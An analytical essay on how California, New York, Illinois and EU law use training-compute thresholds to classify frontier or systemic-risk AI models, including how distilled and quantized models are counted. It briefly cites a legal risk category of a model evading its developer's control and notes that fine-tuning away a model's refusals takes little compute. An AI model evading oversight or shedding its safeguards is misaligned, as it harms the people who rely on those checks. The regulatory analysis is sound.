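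The usual reply is to screen models in stages. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends starting with training compute, which is easy to measure early on but is "a very imperfect proxy for risk". Models above the compute threshold get closer scrutiny, and those with dangerous capabilities need additional safeguards. Executive Order 14110 made a similar division. It described dangerous models, but until officials could write more detailed criteria, it used a compute threshold to decide who had to report to the government.

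In principle, a regulator could set a limit on risk itself rather than on capabilities, as other industries do. Under American aviation rules, the probability of a failure that prevents a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable for this, and they warn that a strict limit could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. They recommend using risk limits to help decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards, and then relying mainly on tests of those capabilities.

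Screening in stages resolves the objection only if the first filter catches most dangerous models. A compute filter is most likely to miss models that achieve a lot with little training, and these are also likely to be cheap. The comparison with known safe models could serve as a backup. A developer would run a few inexpensive benchmarks on any new model and do the full dangerous-capability tests only if it outperformed the best model already shown to be safe. This would be a small burden for most developers, though it could miss a model that is mediocre overall but very good in one dangerous field.

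Even that would not be enough if dangerous models became cheap to train as well as to run. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals partly depend on training remaining expensive. If millions of people could make such models, governments might have to put more effort into regulating their use and defending against attacks.

### Applying the test to the five cases

Claude Opus 5.5, the cheaper new flagship in case A, qualifies as a frontier model under this definition, even with its safeguards. Anthropic treats it as able to help a person with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, which is very close to the first danger on the executive order's list.

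Sol and Luna, the smaller GPT-6 models in case B, would each need to be tested to determine whether they qualify. Sol is more likely to qualify than Luna. It nearly matched Anthropic's Fable 5 on a coding benchmark, though a coding score is weak evidence of biological capability. Fable 5 was capable enough for Anthropic to give it expanded biological safeguards.

Fast mode, in case C, has the same status as the standard version because the model is the same. Faster output could help an attacker exploit a vulnerability before it is fixed, but neither definition takes speed into account. A lower-precision copy of a dangerous model is probably still dangerous unless the rounding noticeably weakens it in the relevant field.

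General capability can't settle whether Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, in case D, is a frontier model in this sense. On Epoch AI's index, it falls between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released under different safety standards. The executive order's minimum size is also hard to apply, because the Qwen model has tens of billions of parameters in total but uses only about 3 billion for each token, and the order didn't specify which number counts. If the model does have a dangerous capability, it will stay in the category even after newer and better models are released.

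In July 2023, when GPT-4 (case E) was the best model in the world, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that no broadly capable model yet appeared to be sufficiently dangerous. GPT-4 was at the frontier in rank and training compute, but by their assessment it had not shown the capacity for severe harm.

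## Frontier as training compute: the legal lines in the United States and the European Union

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, any foundation model whose training takes more than 10^26 operations, whether on integers or on floating-point numbers, is a frontier model. A model above that threshold counts even if it is harmless or not especially good. The law's duties concern "catastrophic risk", the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A model trained with less compute is outside the law even if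 it could do these things.

### The same line in three states

The total of 10^26 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes by the developer. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model and intends to use that much compute on it, so the law can apply before the model is finished.

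If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. Revenue does not affect whether a model counts as a frontier model, so a start-up's model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is a frontier model in California.

New York adopted the same definition. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original act also limited coverage to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. Lawmakers later removed that limit and a clause on distillation.

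Under the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new frontier model, covering details such as its intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarize their risk assessments for each new frontier model.

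Illinois uses the same line, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the state adds a yearly independent audit of large developers. An engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, only encourages frontier developers to report incidents with foundation models below the line. Under that version, a company could have to report an accident with its flagship model but not the same accident with a smaller model below the line.

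The draft federal Great American AI Act also uses 10^26.

### The European presumption

The European threshold is ten times lower and serves a different purpose. *Article 51*, in the AI Act Service Desk's official text as of July 27, 2026, classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

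A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the line or learning that a model will reach it. With the notification, it can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. Below the line, the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers, among other things, the model's size, its benchmark results and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered businesses there can use it, so a cheap and popular model could attract the Commission's attention for its reach alone.

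For a foundation model, passing 10^26 FLOP is therefore both necessary and sufficient in California. In the EU, passing 10^25 is neither. Four invented models show the difference:

| Training compute | Capabilities | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Match the best | Frontier model | Systemic-risk model |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Far below the best | Frontier model | Presumed systemic-risk model, but the developer can contest it |
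| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Far below the best | Not a frontier model | Presumed systemic-risk model, but the developer can contest it |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Match the best | Not a frontier model | No presumption, but the Commission can designate it |

The last row is the one that matters for cheap models. California has no way to reach that model short of changing the law.

The European classification has had more force since August 2, 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

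### How 10^26 became the American number

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the 10^26 line. It required companies to tell the government about current or planned training above the line, describe how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). The order set a much lower line, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

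The first model to exceed 10^26 operations, by Epoch AI's estimates, was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. So the order's threshold probably never applied to a model on sale, although it did apply to training under way.

The first version of SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, used the same number and included the clause described earlier, on models expected to perform like a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That clause would have covered many cheap models. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model of late 2024, scores 142.7 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. GPT-5.4 nano scores 146.5 and Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B scores 144.1, so both would probably have been covered.

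The clause would also have been hard to apply, because no model released in 2024 seems to have used 10^26 FLOP. A regulator would have had to guess how well a model trained with that much compute would have performed.

Together with the compute line, the $100 million minimum training cost that replaced this clause implies a price:

$100 million / 10^26 FLOP = $1 per 10^18 FLOP

When compute costs more than that, any model above the compute line also meets the cost test. When it costs less, the cost test is stricter. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 per hour. A training run of just over 10^26 FLOP then costs about $139 million, and the bill covers the model. If the rent halves, the same run costs about $69 million, and the bill no longer covers the identical model.

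So the cost floor would have exempted more and more large models as hardware became cheaper. It was meant to spare small companies. The $500 million revenue tier in the later laws does this more directly, by easing small developers' duties without changing which models count.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for compute thresholds. They argue that training compute is the most suitable way to identify models that deserve a closer look, mainly because a developer can estimate it before training. The calculation needs only the planned hardware:

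C = number of chips × seconds of training × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

A company with 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each with a peak of 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, would perform about 3.1 × 10^18 operations per second if it achieved 40% of the peak. At that rate, the company would know when planning a training run that it would pass the European line after 37 days and the American one after just over a year.

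A compute threshold is also hard to game. A developer can stay below it by training less, but with the same methods, a model trained on less compute is generally less capable and so less risky. Because large training runs are expensive, a threshold mostly doesn't affect small companies and universities.

Outsiders can in principle check the number too. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and can confirm this without seeing the model. In practice, the public can check very little. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) found that developers had not directly reported the compute of any leading model, and that almost none of those from the past year had even a rough outside estimate. Existing estimates can be wrong by a factor of up to 30, so a model estimated at 3 × 10^25 FLOP could have used anywhere from 10^24, well below the European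 line, to 9 × 10^26, well above the American one.

Regulators are in a better position because developers have to give them the figure, but regulators mostly have to take it on trust. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that an open letter in November urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers report about their compute and test results.

Heim and Koessler, too, want regulators to use compute only as a first filter. They say regulators could require precautions for models above the compute threshold but should let developers drop those that prove unnecessary. They think risk estimates and capability tests are better proxies for danger than compute, but too hard to carry out early enough.

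The state laws roughly follow this advice. They use compute to determine which models are covered, then require each large developer's framework to define the capability levels that could pose a catastrophic risk. But the state laws don't apply those levels to a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations, while the EU can still cover such a model by designating it.

### Which compute to count

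Heim and Koessler also recommended counting only pre-training, the initial run on a large body of text. In 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the highest figure they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so a regulator that counted fine-tuning would have to keep recalculating the total.

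The American laws, however, also count the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the preamble to the EU Act adds the compute used to generate synthetic data (training text produced by an AI model). Later developments mostly support this broader count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. Reasoning models such as o1 get much of their ability from training after pre-training and from longer reasoning when they are used.

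Erben and colleagues therefore recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They admit that their guidance is based on limited data, because DeepSeek was the only leading maker of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training.

California counts compute from both pre-training and reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A model that uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier model there, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. It would fall below the threshold if only pre-training counted.

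### What a fixed line gets wrong

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Suppose that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year, while the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, which is roughly the growth rate that Heim and Koessler report for the period since 2010. Starting both at 10^26 FLOP in 2024 gives:

| Year | Compute needed to match a 10^26 model of 2024 | Largest training run |
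|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 2027 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

In this example, by 2025 a developer could match the 2024 model using less compute than the American threshold, and by 2027 using less than the European one. The American threshold equals the compute of the largest training run in 2024 but is less than a fiftieth of the largest run's compute in 2027. A fixed threshold therefore misses some capable models while still covering models that are far from the best.

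Techniques applied after pre-training further weaken the link between training compute and capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore perform like an unenhanced one trained with 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, came first in Hobbhahn and colleagues' ranking. Because the model is small, Epoch AI thinks it was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. That would put it below even the European line, at least before counting any compute inherited from a larger model.

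None of these laws counts the compute a model uses to answer, so letting a model think for longer can improve its results without bringing it any closer to the legal threshold.

Heim and Koessler respond that efficiency improves gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust, and that it reflects better methods rather than an attempt to evade the rules. They think Hooker, an earlier critic of compute thresholds, raised relevant problems but overlooked the purpose of a first filter. They also mention "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for better algorithms. The 2026 model in the example above, trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would have an effective compute of about 10^26 FLOP by 2024 standards. Using effective compute would solve much of the problem, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

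It is hard to know whether to raise or lower the line. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they let developers build an equally dangerous model with less compute. But a growing number of models are above the line, many of them from companies with modest resources, which is a reason to raise it.

The disagreement is about the purpose of the compute threshold. A threshold meant to identify models with a fixed capacity to cause harm should fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to identify the most advanced models of the day should rise as training runs grow. A lawmaker who wants to identify both kinds of model therefore needs two tests.

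Erben and colleagues choose the second purpose. They argue that tracking a fixed level of capability through compute becomes harder as efficiency improves, and that thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They propose no new figure for the European threshold but recommend reviewing it regularly and adjusting it as the field changes. Their study doesn't represent the Commission's position. Under their approach, a cheap model with last year's best capabilities is meant to fall outside the rules, even if it is as dangerous as its predecessors were.

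### How many models are above the lines

Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and it identified another 22 that might also have reached that threshold. Where developers gave too little information, it often estimated training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. Claude 3 Opus, which it put at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would fall below the threshold if that estimate were too high by the same factor.

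Epoch AI gave figures for 25 of the 33 models, and only two were above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The other eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no figure. A European threshold of 10^26 would thus have covered between 2 and 10 of the listed models, at best barely as many as Erben and colleagues wanted.

That would soon have changed. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the number of notable models (those that are state of the art, highly cited or otherwise important) above 10^26 under three scenarios.

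| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

The researchers first projected the largest training run of each year from spending on hardware, the performance it buys and the length of the run. They then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one roughly as in the past, and counted how many would pass the line. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year.

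The projections date from May 2025, and no newer edition seems to exist. They count each large training run once, however many versions a developer makes from it. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model because DeepSeek built R1 from V3. A law that treats each version as a separate model would cover more models than the projections count.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects that between 103 and 306 foundation models will exceed the lower line of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. It is hard to see how so many models could all be the "most advanced."

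A law could avoid this by covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest known run. In mid-2025, that run was Grok-3's, so the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Six models with known compute figures would have met it, and up to eight without figures might have too, for a total between 6 and 14. In Epoch AI's median scenario, about 11 notable models a year would meet such a threshold in 2030.

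That is near the number Erben and colleagues wanted, and it would not need new legislation every few years. But a developer would have to know how much compute its competitors had used, which they keep secret. A regulator that receives the figures could publish the threshold without naming the company that set it, but the threshold might still move during a developer's training run.

### Whether the thresholds have changed

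The EU doesn't seem to have changed its threshold since April 2026, when Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The official text still set the threshold at 10^25 in late July, and Uuk's November 24 summary of European developments mentions no change.

In an internal note from early February, the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If these are the criteria for designation, the Commission has put off work on the part of the law best suited to capable models below the threshold.

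Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". It can make the change by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that doesn't need a new vote on the whole law. Parliament and the member states normally have three months to object, so a change adopted in December 2026 would probably not apply before March 2027.

In California, only the legislature can change the compute threshold. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year so that "frontier model" continues to mean models at the frontier of AI development. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and none seem to have appeared by early December 2026. New York's first report with recommended updates is due a year later, and the engrossed Illinois bill sets a date of January 1, 2029.

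The instruction to the department treats 10^26 as a proxy for relative capability, although the definition does not compare models with one another.

### What the two lines do with the five cases

Because developers keep their figures secret, the entries for the newest models are judgments based on older or similar models.

| Case | Above 10^25 (EU presumption)? | Above 10^26 (California, New York, Illinois)? |
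|---|---|---|
| A: Claude Opus 5.5 | Almost certainly | Probably |
| B: GPT-6 Sol | Probably | Unclear |
| B: GPT-6 Luna | Unclear | Probably not |
| C: Fast mode for Claude Opus 5.5 | Same as the standard version | Same as the standard version |
| D: Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B | No | No |
| E: GPT-4 | Yes, by Epoch AI's estimate | No, by the same estimate |

The best clue to Opus 5.5's training compute is Epoch AI's speculative estimate that Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train in 2025. If Anthropic used at least as much for Opus 5.5, a much stronger successor, then Opus 5.5 is above both legal lines, regardless of its lower price.

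The price cuts for Sol and Luna are equally weak evidence of training compute, since Franzen reported that OpenAI credited them to better inference and caching. Model size matters more. If Sol used 200 billion parameters for each token and Luna used 20 billion, then by the 6 × N × D rule Sol would pass the European line with about 8 trillion training tokens and the American one with about 83 trillion. Luna would need ten times as many in each case. Reinforcement learning would add to both models' compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's earlier mini models were below 10^25 FLOP, which is a reason to expect a low figure for Luna, though training budgets have grown since then.

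If Luna's training compute is below 10^26 operations, OpenAI doesn't have to publish the report that the state laws require for a new frontier model. OpenAI would still be a large frontier developer if it had trained another model above that threshold, as it almost certainly has with Astra. A regulated frontier developer could therefore sell a model that isn't legally a frontier model.

Fast mode uses the same trained model, so its training compute is the same to the last operation.

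The Qwen model falls far below both lines. Reaching even the European one would have required more than 500 trillion training tokens. The Commission could still designate the model, but only if it found that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The benchmark scores wouldn't support that finding, so the Commission would have to rely on how widely businesses use the model.

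Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one. The EU presumption therefore applies to GPT-4, even though it scores 20 points below GPT-5.4 nano. OpenAI would have a strong argument for rebutting the presumption. Grok-3 took more than four times the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and California's definition has no presumption for xAI to rebut. Grok-3 will therefore still be a frontier model in California when much cheaper models outperform it, unless the legislature changes the definition.

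## How the laws count distilled and other derived models

When a developer makes a small model from a flagship, the small model's legal status depends on how much of the flagship's compute counts toward its own total. In the European Union, all of it counts if the small model reuses the flagship's parameters. If the developer instead distills the flagship by training a new model from scratch on the flagship's outputs, the compute used to train the flagship doesn't count, but the compute used to generate those outputs usually does. California's law treats reused parameters in much the same way and doesn't mention distillation.

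### The European rules

The details are in guidelines the European Commission adopted on July 18, 2025. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Under paragraph 23, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities. The lifecycle includes anything the same company does to the model afterwards, before or after release. The company's fine-tuned or lower-precision version is therefore legally the same model as the original, even if the company sells it under another name at a tenth of the price.

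According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, the April 2025 draft let a company use up to a third of the original training compute to change its own model before the rule on modified models applied. The final text has no such limit for a company's own models, so the compute from each update is added to the model's total. A model that starts at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and gets two updates of 1.5 × 10^24 each ends up at 1.1 × 10^25, above the European threshold of 10^25. The Commission therefore tells developers to keep tracking the total after release.

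Paragraph 23 also affects deadlines. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring into compliance any model that was on the EU market before August 2, 2025, and the Commission applies this deadline to the model's whole lifecycle. A version released in 2026 but built on such a model's pre-training run therefore seems to get the same 2027 deadline.

Paragraph 23 is less clear about students. The Commission lists distillation there among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, but doesn't say whether a student is a new model. A student trained from scratch on trillions of tokens has had its own large pre-training run, so the natural reading is that it is new. This was more explicit in the draft, under which a second large pre-training run by the same company produced a distinct model.

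The annex to the guidelines covers which compute to count. As a general rule, developers should count everything that contributes to a model's capabilities.

| Compute used for | Does it count toward the European line? | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other training that changes the parameters | Yes | 119 |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including data the developer throws away | Yes | 120 |
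| Training models whose parameters the developer merges or reuses | Yes | 121 |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | 122 |
| Training the teacher in distillation | No | 122 |
| Training helper models, such as those that grade answers | No | 122 |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | 122 |

The law firm DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says that distilled and quantized versions "must take into account the FLOPs used in creating the original model". That is right for quantized versions, which keep the original's parameters in rounded form, but it contradicts paragraph 122 on distillation.

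The European Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dates the guidelines to July 18, 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to July 18, 2026 in one place and April 28, 2026 in another. The contents it describes match the 2025 text, so the later dates are probably mistakes rather than signs of a newer version.

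### A worked example

Suppose that a company trains a flagship with 500 billion active parameters on 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It then trains a student with 30 billion parameters from scratch on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, the student's own training takes

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

If the flagship wrote all 20 trillion tokens, and the company kept them private, the company must add the compute for writing them, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token:

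2 × (500 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^25 FLOP

Generating the data with the flagship would then have taken more than five times as much compute as training the student on it. The table compares this student with other models the company could make.

| Model | Compute that counts in the EU | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 3 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 4-bit copy of the flagship | 3 × 10^26 | Yes |
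| Fine-tuned copy, with 1% more compute | 3.03 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Flagship pruned to 30 billion parameters | At least 3 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Student, if the flagship wrote all 20 trillion tokens | 2.36 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Student, if the flagship wrote 2 trillion of them | 5.6 × 10^24 | No |

The student passes the threshold once the flagship has generated more than 6.4 trillion tokens for it. The EU would count more than 50 times as much compute for the pruned model as for the student in the last row, even though the two models could be the same size, cost the same to run and get the same scores.

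In distillation, the teacher can read existing text instead of writing new text. It gives a probability for every possible next token, and the student learns to imitate those probabilities. Reading a token takes the flagship about as much compute as writing one, so 20 trillion tokens would again add 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission doesn't discuss this method, but its general rule seems to cover it, since paragraph 122 exempts only the compute used to train the teacher.

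A stricter quality filter could turn a student model into a presumed systemic-risk model, because the developer has to count the compute for samples it discards. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. If the flagship generated 20 trillion tokens and the company kept only the best 2 trillion, filling the rest of the training set with human writing, the student's total would be back at 2.36 × 10^25 FLOP.

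The compute used to generate training data can also count toward more than one model. Suppose the company uses the flagship's 20 trillion tokens to train a second student with only 5 billion parameters. Training this student takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but the total rises to 2.06 × 10^25 when the compute used to generate the data is included, and that compute makes up 97% of it. The law would presume that this small model is among the most advanced in the world. The company could contest the presumption and would probably win, but it would have to notify the Commission first.

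Publishing the synthetic data would lower the compute count. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. If the company published all 20 trillion tokens, the larger student's count would fall to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, even though the model would be unchanged. Few companies would give competitors such a valuable dataset just to lower the count, but a developer that publishes its data for other reasons would also get the lower count.

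Merging can also push a model over the threshold. Two models trained separately on 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would count as 1.2 × 10^25 once a developer combined their parameters. Erben and colleagues warn that merging usually improves a model much less than one would expect from this total. They would count the base model only once if both models are fine-tuned versions of it. For a mixture of experts assembled from several existing models, they would count only the largest, though they admit that developers could use this to hide compute. The Commission makes no such exception for reused parameters.

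### When another company modifies a model

The EU uses a different test when another company modifies the model. Someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it becomes the provider of a new model only if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is fine-tuning that uses a third of the original model's training compute. For the invented flagship, that is 10^26 FLOP, which almost nobody could reach.

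If the modifier can't know or estimate how much compute the original took, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the flagship would therefore become a provider if it didn't know the flagship's training compute, but not if it did. Developers tend to keep these figures secret, so the lower threshold may apply often.

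The new provider of a modified model usually only has to document its own changes. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the modified version is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the new provider has to notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen "only in exceptional circumstances". DLA Piper is less sure, because its lawyers have seen organizations quickly change what open models could do by fine-tuning them with relatively little data and far less than a third of the original compute. The one-third figure is only an indication, so a modification that used less compute could in principle be enough. For instance, training a dangerous model to stop refusing harmful requests would change its risk a great deal with very little compute.

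### California and New York

California's SB 53 addresses derived models in one sentence. In CounselStack's copy of the statute, a model's total compute includes the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". A lower-precision or fine-tuned copy of the hypothetical flagship is therefore a frontier model, because the original training run took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the American threshold.

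The student is harder to classify because the law doesn't mention distillation. On a narrow reading, the company hasn't modified the flagship, because its parameters are unchanged, and the student's own run of 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP counts as its original training run. It's unclear whether California also counts the compute used to write the training data, but here it doesn't matter, since the total would still be only 2.36 × 10^25 FLOP. The flagship would have to write about 96 trillion tokens for the total to reach 10^26 FLOP.

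On a broad reading, the flagship is the "preceding foundation model", and distillation is a material modification that puts its abilities into a smaller form. The flagship's 3 × 10^26 FLOP then count toward the student's total, so any student of that flagship is a frontier model, however small. This reading fits the law's purpose, because a student may pick up the dangerous abilities the law addresses. But it fits the wording badly, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change an existing model, and "other material modifications" most naturally means more changes of that sort.

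| Model | SB 53, narrow reading | SB 53, broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit or fine-tuned copy | Frontier model | Frontier model |
| Student, if the flagship wrote 2 trillion tokens | Not a frontier model | Frontier model |
| Student, if the flagship wrote 20 trillion tokens | Not a frontier model | Frontier model |

When a start-up fine-tunes another company's frontier model, the result is still a frontier model under SB 53, because the original training run counts. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A start-up that added only 1% to the original training compute hasn't used that much, so it probably isn't a frontier developer.

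Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains that New York's RAISE Act originally had a clause covering distilled models, but the amendments of March 2026 removed it and adopted California's language. A company could cite the deletion as evidence that New York lawmakers intended the narrow reading, but they may simply have wanted the two states' laws to match. The argument is even weaker in California, because a different legislature wrote the language there.

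### Lighter duties for "similarly safe or safer" models

A smaller model in the same family may not require much extra work, even if it is above the EU's threshold. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily use to show they comply with the AI Act, has lighter duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the company has already assessed.

Siméon Campos, who founded the risk-management organization SaferAI, gave a hypothetical example in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025). Anthropic trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at the same time and plans to release all three. If it can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has very little left to do for the two smaller models.

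In the worked example, the student trained on 20 trillion of the flagship's tokens would be presumed to be a systemic-risk model, but the company could rely largely on its assessment of the flagship. This also makes the 97% problem less serious. The 5-billion-parameter student is over the threshold because of its teacher, but the teacher's safety assessment would cover most of what the company needs to bring the student to market.

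The condition about similar safeguards could exclude some small siblings, such as Haiku 4.5, which had lighter safeguards than Sonnet 4.5. As Campos describes the clause, a company that wants the lighter duties has to give its small model safeguards similar to the flagship's, even if the small model doesn't need them. Otherwise, it has to assess the small model more fully. Either choice seems reasonable. The lighter duties would be dangerous if a company could use the flagship's good results to justify removing safeguards from the sibling.

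### Is distillation a loophole?

Maldonado argues that developers can reach high capability without a large training run by starting from a model that already has it. Distillation, quantization, pruning and sparse upcycling (turning an ordinary model into a mixture of experts) produce models that behave much like a larger model at a fraction of the cost. As a result, models with the same capabilities can fall under different rules.

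Of the four methods, only distillation can leave most of the original model's compute out of the new model's total, and only if the student is trained from scratch. Quantization, pruning and sparse upcycling all start from existing parameters, and the compute used to produce those parameters counts under both the European guidelines and the more natural reading of SB 53.

How much this matters depends partly on who trains the student. A company that distills its own flagship is already a frontier developer because of that flagship, so it avoids only the separate report for the student. A company that distills someone else's flagship could avoid the state laws altogether, because it might never train a model above 10^26 FLOP. At $20 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Opus 5.5, buying 2 trillion tokens would cost $40 million, which is a lot for a start-up but far less than the cost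 of training a flagship.

In the EU, the Commission could still designate a capable distilled model as posing systemic risk even if it fell below the compute threshold. Erben and colleagues rely on this power when they defend compute thresholds against the objection that small models keep getting better.

How much it matters that students are left out also depends on what the threshold is for. It matters little if lawmakers want to find the most advanced models of the day, since a student is usually weaker than its teacher, which they already cover. But the gap is serious if they want to find every model that could help someone build a weapon, because a student slightly worse than a dangerous teacher may still be dangerous, and it is cheaper to run and easier to copy.

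### Whether anyone can count synthetic data

Companies object that there is no standard method for measuring training compute, and synthetic data is one of the hardest parts to measure. Erben and colleagues divide the compute behind synthetic data into three parts: training the model that generates it, running that model, and training the new model on the result. The compute used to run the generating model varies enormously with the quality filter, since a developer might keep one answer in ten or one in a hundred. A company may also reuse a dataset years later to train entirely different models.

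The compute behind data from outside is harder to count. UltraFeedback, a public dataset for teaching models which answers people prefer, draws on 17 models, many of them closed models whose compute only their developers know. An auditor can't reliably tell from the text alone whether an AI wrote it, let alone which one.

The Commission's rules settle some of these questions. Developers have to count everything the writer model produced, including what the filter removed. They don't have to count the writer model's training or any public data, so they can leave out UltraFeedback. The Commission accepts an estimate as long as the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%.

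The objection is therefore weak for a small sibling. The company knows how many active parameters its flagship has and can log how many tokens the flagship writes. To estimate the compute, it only has to multiply the two numbers and double the result. Discarded data complicates this slightly, because the Commission exempts failed experiments in generating data, and a company might be tempted to describe many of its discards that way.

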